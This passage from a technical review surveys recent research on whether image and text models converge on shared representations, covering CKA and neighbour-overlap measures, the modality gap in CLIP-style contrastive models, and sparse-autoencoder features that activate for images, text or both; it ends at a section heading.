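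The separately trained pairs also scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, even though those models learned from matching images and captions. The contrastive loss compares images with captions but never with other images, so a model can be good at retrieving captions even if an image's nearest neighbours don't match its caption's. The text encoders also differ. The separately trained pairs used large, recent text-embedding models, while CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, so Herbst's team had to split longer captions and average the parts. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which its developers trained to embed images and text together, had the highest overlap between images and text.

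### Chance and calibration

CKA also has a chance level, which can be much higher than that of neighbour overlap. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this level grows with the length of the vectors relative to the number of items. In Huh's experiment, the vectors could be up to eight times as long as the number of items. Reporting only the best-scoring pair of layers inflates the score further. A 24-layer and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs, any of which might score well by luck. Since stronger models tend to have longer vectors and more layers, their scores could rise without a real increase in similarity.

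To correct for this, Gröger's team shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold $t$ that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - t}{1 - t},\ 0\right)$$

After calibration, CKA's correlation with language ability across the models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbour overlap's correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger's team conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on global structure, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They describe the CKA trend as largely gone, though the correlation is still about half its original value.

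Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself can remove a trend. The threshold depends on whichever layers have the highest chance level, and these may not be the layers with the best real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. Calibration gives 0.33 and 0.29, which reverses their order. In the original LLaMA family, calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi's team instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the networks, the calibrated trend kept its sign, so global convergence is still an open question.

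In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and counts only which items are close. They therefore built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each representation, it finds the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items with the smallest total length of links, and then measures the share of links that two trees have in common. This share also rose with model size, even after calibration.

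However, this is weak evidence for global convergence. Shi and colleagues point out that every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap at $k = 1$, which would explain why the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 in You's experiments.

You's results on distances are more informative. The researchers gave each shared neighbour less weight the more its distance differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference reduces the weight to 0.39, the overlap fell to 39% of its original value. With stricter settings, the increase in overlap with model size also flattened. Distances clearly match less well between the models than neighbours do, but the mismatch need not be large, since a difference of about 10% in every distance would explain the drop.

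### More items, and more than one caption per image

In a small collection, two models may give an item the same nearest neighbour because there are few alternatives. If the collection contains only one other photograph of a car, it will be a car photograph's nearest neighbour in both models. If it contains thousands, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same position, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make.

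*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the same queries and enlarging the collection searched for neighbours. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million at that size, but more than 99% of the neighbours differ between the two models. In a collection of a million items, stronger language models also no longer tended to have more overlap with vision models.

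The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. For a million items, this means comparing the 10,000 nearest, which tests only whether the models agree about broad regions. Shi's team reply that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the drop reflects the change of scale. Koepke's team agree that the test becomes stricter, but two models of the same modality still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so strictness alone doesn't explain why image and text models overlap so little. Huh's 0.16 is best understood as agreement about broad regions.

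A different problem arises when an image has several captions or a caption has several images. Koepke's team used a collection with 12 generated images per caption. An image's nearest neighbours are then often other images of the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be a different caption. The overlap between image and caption neighbours fell as the team added images, and also when they added captions for each image, even though they had relaxed the rule for counting a match. It stayed stable under a version of the measure that groups the duplicates and adjusts the number of neighbours to the local density. The team therefore treats the drop as a flaw in the usual measure, not as evidence that the models disagree.

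They also tested whether the original trend holds for newer language models. It partly held on tests close to ordinary text prediction, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning, newer models had less overlap with DINOv2 than the old trend predicts. Herbst and colleagues reply that the Wikipedia captions hide the trend. Across 21 language models, overlap correlated with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, at 0.46 on the Wikipedia data and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length still gave 0.59, so how well a caption describes the picture seems to matter more than its length. However, Herbst's team also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result supports the trend for broad regions but doesn't address the finding from larger collections.

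### Which content corresponds?

To find out what the models agree on, Koepke's team used ImageNet photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words. Besides CKA, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' pairwise distances. Agreement between image and text models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision models on CKA, but only 51 to 58% on RSA. RSA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three main directions of variation in each space, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. Agreement stopped increasing once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

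Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Their results within categories fit this less well. Among photographs of the same class, RSA between image and text models was 77 to 85% of that between vision models. For class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to vision models, image and text models therefore agree about as well within classes as between them, so their disagreement isn't limited to fine distinctions.

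Herbst's team found that about 100 of the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in a language model's space capture most of its neighbour overlap with a vision model. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such shared dimensions might contain. The researchers summarised each of 162 vision models in 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension reappeared in the other models. People then judged whether the images that scored highest on a dimension shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions but in only 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% involved a concept.

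The dimensions that models share are easier to describe than those specific to one model, but both mattered about equally to a model's similarity structure. Word embeddings and descriptions generated by language models supported the human labels. However, all 162 models were vision models, so the results do not show whether language models organise their own representations along the same dimensions. Captions mostly name objects and scenes, so the concepts that vision models share may well be the ones that correspond best to language.

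*Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of VLMs into object, attribute and relation errors. For a picture of a black dog chasing a white cat, "a horse" gets an object wrong. "A white dog and a black cat" names the right objects but gets their attributes wrong, and "a cat chasing a dog" gets the relation between them wrong.

The last two descriptions use the right words in the wrong combination. A model that represented a caption as the sum of its word vectors, a "bag of words", would give "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" the same embedding. It could still retrieve captions well, because few other captions in an ordinary collection mention both a dog and a cat. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that CLIP and similar models often behave this way. For example, given an image of a horse eating grass,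 they don't reliably score "the horse is eating the grass" higher than "the grass is eating the horse".

CLIP's text encoder receives the words in order, so its design does not force it to confuse captions that differ only in word order. But its training rarely penalizes this confusion, because a batch of random captions almost never contains the same words rearranged. Yuksekgonul's team found that adding rearranged captions as wrong answers during training improved the results.

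None of the four measures would reveal this failure on an ordinary collection of captioned photographs. A caption and its rearranged version could have the same neighbours, similarities and match, so a model that could not tell them apart would score as high as one that understood the difference. A test has to offer both captions for one picture, so that guessing gives 50%. The 2023 results concern CLIP and similar models, so they don't show how current generative VLMs perform.

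## Why do image and text embeddings lie apart in a shared space?

CLIP's image and text embeddings remain apart after training, a separation called the modality gap, even though the contrastive loss rewards high similarity between a picture and its caption.

### Measuring the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the gap its name. They measured it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

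$$\vec{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length 1. For CLIP and 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, this vector has a length of 0.82. The researchers found similar gaps in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

A small example shows how a gap affects search. Each item has three coordinates, one for "cat", one for "dog" and one for modality. The modality coordinate is 1 for images and −1 for texts.

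| Item | Vector | Cosine with the text "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Text "cat" (the query) | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Text "dog" | (0, 1, −1) | 0.5 |
| Image of a cat | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Image of a dog | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 |

A search for "cat" among the images alone returns the cat image, because its cosine with the query is 0, while the dog image's is −0.5. In a mixed pool of images and texts, the text "dog" ranks first, because a different animal lowers the cosine by only 0.5, while a different modality lowers it by 1.

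The difference of means describes this example well, since the two averages differ only in the third coordinate. But it doesn't depend on how images and captions are paired. Suppose two images lie at the east and west points of a circle and their captions at the north and south points. Both averages are at the centre, so the measured gap is 0, even though each image is at a right angle to its caption.

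The difference of means also ignores how much of the space the embeddings use. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, therefore proposed the Relative Modality Gap:

$$\text{RMG} = \frac{m}{w + m}$$

$m$ is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and $w$ is the average distance between two items of the same modality. Distance here is $(1 - \cos)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1. In the cat-and-dog example, $m$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.25, so the RMG is 0.67.

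The distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding can shrink a lot when the embeddings get shorter. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters on top of a frozen image-text model, FLAVA. The adapters end in a softmax, so each embedding becomes a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. On COCO, one of these adapters reduced the distance between the averages from 0.81 to 0.012. But such vectors can be very short. One spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates has a length of only 0.03. When the researchers divided the distance by the typical spread within each modality, it fell less, from 1.00 to 0.24.

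On Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, adding the softmax to the same adapter reduced the raw distance from 0.246 to 0.022 but increased the adjusted distance from 0.277 to 0.324. The paper's headline reduction of 97 to 99% therefore overstates how well the two modalities mix. Image-text retrieval was also slightly worse with the softmax in all 12 comparisons on the two collections.

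The cat-and-dog example is still a fair first approximation of real models. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using CLIP and SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and an embedding's position along it was enough to tell images from texts perfectly. However, subtracting each modality's average left the image and text distributions distinguishable in 21 of the 23 combinations.

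### Separate cones before training

Liang and colleagues trace the gap between image and text embeddings to the random weights at the start of training. Each encoder's embeddings fill only a narrow cone of the space. Two randomly chosen images have an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in CLIP's vision transformer and 0.99 in an untrained ResNet.

The nonlinear functions between an encoder's layers push its embeddings into a narrow cone. For example, the vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, but a ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Liang's team prove that a random layer followed by a ReLU will very probably raise the cosine similarity of two inputs, unless they are already very close. The cone therefore gets narrower with depth. Its direction depends on the random weights, and the team got 25 separate cones when they gave the same data to 25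 random initialisations of one model. The embeddings of two encoders with different random weights therefore lie apart even before training.

To find out how much the starting position matters, the researchers trained CLIP from scratch on COCO with and without an initial gap. With ordinary random weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, the initial gap was only 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. The starting position therefore affects the size of the final gap, but training also creates a gap when there is almost none at the start.

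Schrodi and colleagues also found that a gap develops even when training starts without one. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appears in an idealised setting that removes differences in initialisation and modality. The paper attributes the gap to contrastive training rather than to the difference between images and text, and so proposes calling it the "contrastive gap".

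### How the loss leaves room for a gap

Because the contrastive loss compares images only with captions, it does not penalise a constant offset between image and text embeddings. In the cat-and-dog example, the modality coordinate lowers every image-text cosine by 0.5. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The gap does affect the loss in another way, because every embedding has length 1 and marking the modality leaves less of that length for the content. Without the third coordinate, the query "cat" would have a cosine of 1 with the cat image and 0 with the dog image, a margin of 1. With it, the cosines are 0 and −0.5, a margin of 0.5. Halving every margin has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling the temperature.

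Smaller margins can lower the loss if the model makes mistakes. An example is an image with two possible captions, a temperature of 0.01 and a margin of 0.05.

| | Loss at margin 0.05 | Loss at margin 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right caption scores higher | 0.007 | 0.079 |
| Wrong caption scores higher | 5.007 | 2.579 |

Halving the margins slightly increases the loss on right answers and greatly reduces it on wrong ones. This lowers the average loss when the model gets more than about 3% of the images wrong. At a temperature of 0.1, that threshold would be 41%.

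Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, make this argument in general form. At a very low temperature, the loss for an image whose own caption does not score highest is approximately

$$\frac{s_{\max} - s_{\text{own}}}{\tau}$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity of the best-scoring wrong caption and $s_{\text{own}}$ that of the image's own. If the model cannot correct the ranking, it can still lower the loss by moving all the similarities towards their average. Captions with nearly equal similarities to an image form a tight cluster some distance away from it.

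One experiment used two image encoders with the same design and initial weights. The encoders received differently distorted versions of the same pictures of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.75 developed, and a simple classifier could always identify which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09, the gap was only 0.07, and at high temperatures the classifier did no better than chance. A gap can therefore develop without two modalities or different starting weights.

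Liang and colleagues had found the same two factors, low temperature and errors, in a simulation with six image-text pairs on a sphere. Two pairs were mismatched, with each image closer to the other pair's caption than to its own. At a low temperature, moving the texts towards the images increased the loss. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the mismatch.

They also moved CLIP's real embeddings and found that the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82. This is weaker evidence, because training had already placed the embeddings where the loss was low. Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. Further training greatly reduced or closed the gap at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, but not at low temperatures.

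CLIP's temperature doesn't fit the argument about margins. CLIP learns its temperature, so training could have raised it instead of shrinking the margins. But the temperature fell to 0.01, the lowest value CLIP's developers allowed, so by the end of training larger margins would probably have lowered the loss further. Mager's account may explain how the gap forms better than it explains why the gap persists in a finished model.

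### Captions that leave things out

Even with a perfect image encoder, a wrong caption would sometimes score higher than the right one, because the same image can have many different captions. A photograph of a dog on a beach might have the caption "a dog", "our summer holiday" or "Rex at six months", and the encoder has to produce one embedding without access to the caption.

Schrodi and colleagues consider information imbalance the main cause of the gap between image and text embeddings, meaning that an image contains much more information than its caption. They trained models on synthetic pictures of digits that varied in thickness, size, colour and other attributes, and changed how many of these attributes the captions named while keeping the pictures the same. They also manipulated the captions in CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images. They conclude that the imbalance produces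 the gap and a bias towards objects over attributes, and that the gap is a by-product of how the model handles uncertainty about the caption.

The digit experiment by Mager and colleagues suggests that the imbalance may not be essential. Neither encoder received richer input than the other, but because of random rotation, cropping and noise, one version of a digit did not fully determine the other, so it was still uncertain which versions belonged together. Sparse captions and incorrect ones are probably the most important sources of such uncertainty in CLIP's training data.

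### A theory in which the loss closes the gap

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion about the loss. They prove that with unlimited data, and encoders that can place embeddings anywhere, the loss is lowest when every image has the same embedding as its caption and the pairs are spread evenly over the sphere, which leaves no gap. They also analyse embeddings that lie in two cones and find that the loss is lowest when both cones point the same way. On this account, the cones that Liang's team found cannot be the cause of the gap.

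Yi and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to dimension collapse, the tendency of embeddings to use fewer dimensions than the space has. If images lie in one flat subspace and texts in another, the angle between their centres cannot be smaller than the smallest angle between the subspaces. Images and captions then align only in the part that both subspaces share. CLIP's embeddings of COCO leave some dimensions unused, and the image and text subspaces overlap only partly.

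The two theories conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mager's team also find no gap for an ideal model that can match every pair. The theories differ on what prevents a real model from reaching that state, and Mager's explanation has better support. Yi's theorem takes the smallest angle between the subspaces as given, so it does not explain why training fails to bring them together. It also applies at any temperature, although the gap in experiments depends heavily on temperature. In Mager's digit experiment, the two encoders initially gave identical embeddings for the same picture, so they used the same subspace, but the embeddings still moved apart. Dimension collapse may correctly describe the geometry of a trained model without being the original cause of the gap.

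### Narrowing the gap after training

If the gap were only a constant offset, subtracting it should improve the model or at least not make it worse. Yi and colleagues compared three ways of modifying CLIP's embeddings without retraining. The table gives the angle between the image and text centres, and the accuracy on two classification tests.

| Method | CIFAR-10: angle | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ImageNet: angle | ImageNet: accuracy |
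|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.7° | 89.0% | 71.0° | 63.3% |
| Shift the means together | 7.0° | 81.0% | 51.7° | 60.4% |
| Delete the dimensions that differ most | 72.5° | 14.9% | 69.7° | 49.5% |
| Project onto the shared subspace | 5.4° | 86.4% | 50.4° | 62.5% |

None of the methods improved accuracy. Liang and colleagues did gain 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points on five tasks by shifting the means, but on three of them the best shift widened the gap. They report the best result from a range of shifts, so luck may account for the smallest gains. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 also made CLIP slightly less likely to match portraits with offensive labels, such as crime-related ones. The rate fell from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 1.1% to 1.0% for Black faces.

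Deleting dimensions reduced accuracy the most. Schrodi and colleagues had found that most dimensions have similar averages for images and texts, but that two of those that differ are enough to separate the modalities perfectly. As they removed the differing dimensions one after another, accuracy dropped sharply and then partly recovered. These dimensions are also among the largest, so rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after a deletion changes which texts are closest to an image.

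Schrodi's team also say that simple shifts don't help because images and texts have different neighbours. For each class, they ranked the other classes by closeness, once using images and once using text. In CLIP, the two rankings disagreed about the order of 34% of class pairs on CIFAR-10 and about 50% on larger sets of classes, which is as much as two random rankings would. The 50% figure is surprising and may exaggerate the disagreement, because Koepke's team found a correlation of 0.79 between class distances in image and text models that had never been trained together.

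Projecting embeddings onto the subspace shared by images and texts does the least harm. In the cat-and-dog example, the images span one plane and the texts another, and the planes meet in a line along (1, −1, 0). Projecting onto that line puts the cat image and cat text at one point and the dog image and dog text at another. In CLIP, the match is imperfect, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the distances among images differing from those among texts. Removing SAE features that activate for only one modality has a similar aim to projection.

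### Retraining without a gap

In their method, xNCE, Mager and colleagues change the contrastive loss so that some of the wrong answers for a text are other texts, and some of the wrong answers for an image are other images. In the cat-and-dog example, the query "cat" would then be compared with the text "dog" as well as the image of a dog. Since the text "dog" scores 0.5 and the matching cat image only 0, the gap between image and text embeddings now increases the loss.

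They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with this method and with the standard loss. Retrieval here means finding the caption for an image.

| Training | Gap | Retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| xNCE, 1% mixing | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% mixing | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

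The model with the smallest gap is by far the worst at both tasks. A high temperature closes the gap, but it also reduces the pressure to distinguish an image's own caption from similar ones. A little mixing removes most of the gap without affecting retrieval.

The ImageNet gain of 2.1 points is harder to interpret, partly because xNCE started from a slightly higher temperature, which the researchers chose after trying several. In tests by Yi's team, an unmodified CLIP with coarser image patches reached 63.3%, so fine-tuning on COCO evidently made all of these models worse at ImageNet, and mixing may mainly have limited that loss.

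Comparing existing models doesn't settle the matter either. Schrodi and colleagues examined 98 contrastive models and found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better, if anything. But larger models and models with longer embeddings tend to perform better anyway. When they controlled for such factors, a smaller gap went with better performance. This is only a correlation, but it removes the apparent evidence that a large gap helps.

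### Is the gap a defect or useful information?

Whether the gap matters depends on what the model has to compare. Sharma and Saxena applied four operations to the same embeddings and tested them on three tasks. "Gap direction" in the table is the single direction that accounts for nearly all of the difference between the average image and text embeddings. The retrieval score is mean recall, the average share of right matches found among the top 1, 5 and 10 results. The mixed search score is NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear near the top.

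| Operation | Classification | Retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the gap direction and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's whole average and rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

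In classification, the gap adds a fixed offset to each class's score. Suppose images average 0.5 along the gap direction. A class name at −0.5 then gets −0.25 added to its score, and one at −0.6 gets −0.30, whatever the picture shows. Removing these offsets changed 27% of predictions. It turned 7.8% of all predictions from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so the offsets helped slightly more often than they hurt. But subtracting the whole average improved accuracy, so the gap is not clearly useful for classification.

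When a system retrieves only captions for an image, or only images for a caption, the constant part of the gap is harmless because every candidate has the same modality. Variation along the gap direction seems to carry useful information, since recall falls when it is removed. It might reflect how well a caption fits pictures in general, although Sharma and Saxena did not test this.

Rescaling the shortened embeddings to unit length can also change how captions rank. Suppose two captions have coordinates of 0.6 and 0.8 along the deleted direction, which leaves them with lengths of 0.8 and 0.6. If their remaining dot products with the image are 0.40 and 0.36, rescaling changes these to 0.50 and 0.60 and reverses the order. (The image's length affects both equally.) Deleting the gap direction lowers recall by 0.071, and rescaling roughly doubles that loss. Sharma and Saxena raised recall from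 0.71 to 0.84, close to the original 0.85, with a correction that both undoes the rescaling and favours candidates that keep a greater length after the deletion. That length depends on the deleted coordinate, so the correction probably also restores some of the deleted information.

The gap harms mixed search, where the results can include both images and text. When Sharma and Saxena counted only matching items of the other modality as relevant, CLIP and SigLIP scored almost exactly 0 because items of the query's own modality filled the top of the list. Deleting the gap direction raised the score to 0.22, while deleting random directions had no effect. On MixBench, where a document can contain an image, text or both, deleting the gap direction raised the score from 0.45 to 0.66, and subtracting the whole averages raised it to 0.69. Sharma and Saxena also tested their account on a contrastive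 model they had not used to develop it. They correctly predicted whether an operation would help or harm in 10 of 12 cases, but ranked the operations correctly for only one of the three tasks.

The gap also causes problems when a system groups images and texts by subject. In the cat-and-dog example, the cat image is 2 away from the text "cat" but only 1.41 from the dog image, so an algorithm that looks for two compact groups will separate images from texts instead of cats from dogs. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) show in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that a constant offset between image and text embeddings adds the same amount to the spread of every group of images and texts on the same subject, but leaves most retrieval rankings unchanged.

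They tested this on a model trained on videos with sound and captions, by moving its embeddings until the gap was 0. The V-measure, which is high when clusters match the true categories, rose by 17.5 points, while retrieval performance hardly changed.

Grassucci and colleagues' retraining results are less clear. On COCO, they added two terms to the loss, one that pulls each image and its caption together and one that spreads the pairs out. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.03, and the V-measure, a test of grouping, rose from 13.0 to 23.6. But a model with a fixed temperature had a gap of only 0.12 and still scored 13.0, although it improved on another grouping test. The added terms may therefore have helped in ways other than closing the gap. Retrieval also fell from 74.6% to 70.3%, which is more than the "marginal" effect they describe.

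Other systems use an image and a text together to make one prediction, such as a diagnosis from a scan and a written report. Each input can contain information that the other lacks, and forcing their embeddings to coincide may discard it. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that narrowing the gap consistently improved such predictions, but the best amount of separation varied by task. The gap was also larger for medical data than for ordinary photographs, which the paper attributes to the lower diversity of medical images and texts.

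## Do images and text activate the same features in a contrastive model?

A photograph of a banana and the caption "a banana" lie in different regions of CLIP's space, but both could activate the same SAE feature. To test this, researchers train one SAE on image and text embeddings together and record which inputs activate each feature. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that almost every feature activates for only one of the two modalities. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, concluded that the features active for both carry the information that matches images to text. Both results can hold for the same model, because the same embeddings can be broken into features in several good ways, and the two teams trained their SAEs with methods that favored different ones.

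### Features that activate for one modality

The modality score compares a feature's average activation on images with its average activation on texts:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\bar z_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar z_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar z_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

A feature that activates only for images scores 1, and one that activates only for texts scores 0. A feature with an average activation of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on texts scores 0.75.

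Papadimitriou's team computed this for BatchTopK SAEs on four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. In each, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and a smaller group scored around 0.5. When the researchers weighted features by average activation, almost none of the weight was in the middle.

Some unimodal features might only mark an embedding as an image or a text. To check, the researchers used each feature's direction as a classifier, taking its dot product with every embedding and measuring how well these products separated images from texts. Many of the strongest features separated them almost perfectly. But a substantial number performed close to chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so their directions hardly distinguish the modalities even though the features activate for only one.

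An SAE feature can activate for only one modality even when its direction is almost perpendicular to the modality axis, because an SAE keeps only the highest activations. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "banana" and the third for modality. A photograph of a banana is (1, 0, 0.5) and its caption is (1, 0, −0.5). A feature with the direction (0.995, 0, 0.1) is almost perpendicular to the modality axis. Its dot product is 1.045 with the photograph and 0.945 with the caption, so if the threshold for activation is 1, the feature activates only for the photograph. Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the SAE projection effect.

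### Bridges between unimodal features

If the banana photograph and its caption activate different features, those features can still make the embeddings similar, provided that their directions are similar. The bridge score measures this for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\,\text{image}}\, z_j^{\,\text{text}}\big]\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The average is over matching image-caption pairs. Two features score high if they tend to be active together and point in similar directions.

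The dot product of two sums is the sum of the dot products between their terms, so the bridge scores add up to the average dot product between the SAE's reconstructions of an image and its caption. Each score is therefore the amount that one pair of features contributes to that average similarity.

In CLIP, a text feature for bananas has strong bridges to separate image features for bananas on a table, bananas in somebody's hand and cut-up bananas. An image feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of caption features. Other bridges link features for actions, such as a man skateboarding, and for properties, such as "wooden" or "black and white".

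However, the bridge score doesn't subtract what two features would contribute by chance. Suppose an image feature and an unrelated text feature are each active half the time, at strength 1, and have a cosine of 0.1. They are both active for a quarter of the pairs, so their bridge score is 0.025. Two banana features that are always active together, but on only 1% of pairs, score 0.009 even with a cosine of 0.9. Yet the banana features help retrieval and the unrelated ones don't, because retrieval depends on how much more similar matching pairs are than mismatched ones. Subtracting the score computed over mismatched pairs would lower the unrelated features' score to 0 and barely change the banana features' score.

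### Two descriptions of the same embeddings

The banana example also shows how an SAE could find either unimodal or shared features in the same model. Its dictionary could have a separate banana feature for each modality, or a shared banana feature and two features that mark the modality.

| | Separate features | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (0.89, 0, 0.45) and (0.89, 0, −0.45) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) |
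| Photograph | First feature at 1.12 | Shared at 1, image marker at 0.5 |
| Caption | Second feature at 1.12 | Shared at 1, text marker at 0.5 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features per input | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of activations | 1.12 | 1.5 |

The two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a dot product of 0.75. In the first dictionary, all of the 0.75 comes from a bridge between two unimodal features. In the second, the shared feature contributes 1 and the two markers contribute −0.25. Both columns describe the same model. An SAE that minimises error and the number of active features will learn the first dictionary.

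The example exaggerates this preference because each input has only one concept. If an image contains 20 concepts, each at strength 1, and the modality coordinate is still 0.5, separate features save only one activation, using 20 instead of 21, and they take up twice as many places in the dictionary. Each would also carry only a twentieth of the modality coordinate, so the image and text versions of a concept would have a cosine similarity of 0.999. An SAE doesn't always merge even two directions that close.

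### The Iso-Energy constraint

Dhimoïla and colleagues add a reason to prefer shared features. They start from the Iso-Energy Assumption, which holds that a concept shared by images and text should have the same average energy in both, where energy is the square of the activation. For a feature $k$ that represents such a concept,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

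The loss they use asks for more than this. For a batch of $b$ matching pairs, it is

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b}\cos\big(z_n^{\,\text{image}},\, z_n^{\,\text{text}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the ordinary loss and $z_n$ is the full list of feature activations for one input. The added term rewards an image and its own caption for activating the same features in the same proportions. A feature that responded to dogs in images and to cats in captions could satisfy the Iso-Energy equation, but it would not earn this reward.

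In the banana example, the photograph and caption share no active features under the first dictionary, so the cosine of their activations is 0. It is 0.8 under the second. If the SAE can use two features per input, both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so even a small $\beta$ is enough to determine the choice between them.

The researchers set $\beta$ to about 0.0001. In their tests on CLIP, smaller values had almost no effect, and values above 0.001 produced features active for every input. Such a feature increases the reward without representing anything. If it is always active at strength 2, and each input otherwise activates one feature of its own at strength 1, any image and any caption have a cosine similarity of 0.8, whether or not they match. The loss includes no mismatched pairs to penalise this. The researchers therefore used the largest $\beta$ that lowered explained variance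 by less than 0.05, and report no always-active features at that setting.

### A test with known features

The added term could produce shared features even if the model has none. Dhimoïla's team tested for this on synthetic embeddings with cosine similarities like CLIP's. Each embedding combined about 20 concepts, and every concept had an image direction and a text direction. In one dataset, the two directions were only slightly more similar than a typical image and its caption, so separate features were correct. In the other, their cosine similarity was 0.999, so one shared feature was correct.

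The first measure below is the earth mover's distance between the learned directions and the true ones. The second pairs each true feature with a learned one and averages the cosine similarity of their activations.

| True features | SAE | Distance to true directions | Match of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Separate | With the constraint | 0.185 | 0.81 |
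| Shared | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Shared | With the constraint | 0.184 | 0.52 |

The constraint made little difference when the concepts were separate, which is evidence that it doesn't create false shared features. When the concepts were shared, the ordinary SAE still split them, even at a cosine of 0.999. The constraint helped a lot here, although a match of 0.52 is far from full recovery. The test also covers only two clear cases. CLIP's concepts could lie anywhere between them, and there may be no correct answer to whether such a concept is one feature or two.

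The ordinary SAE here was a matching pursuit SAE. Dhimoïla and colleagues point out that other types of SAE resist learning two very similar directions, whereas matching pursuit SAEs don't and may even be biased towards learning duplicates. Part of the ordinary SAE's failure may therefore be specific to this type.

### Results on six models

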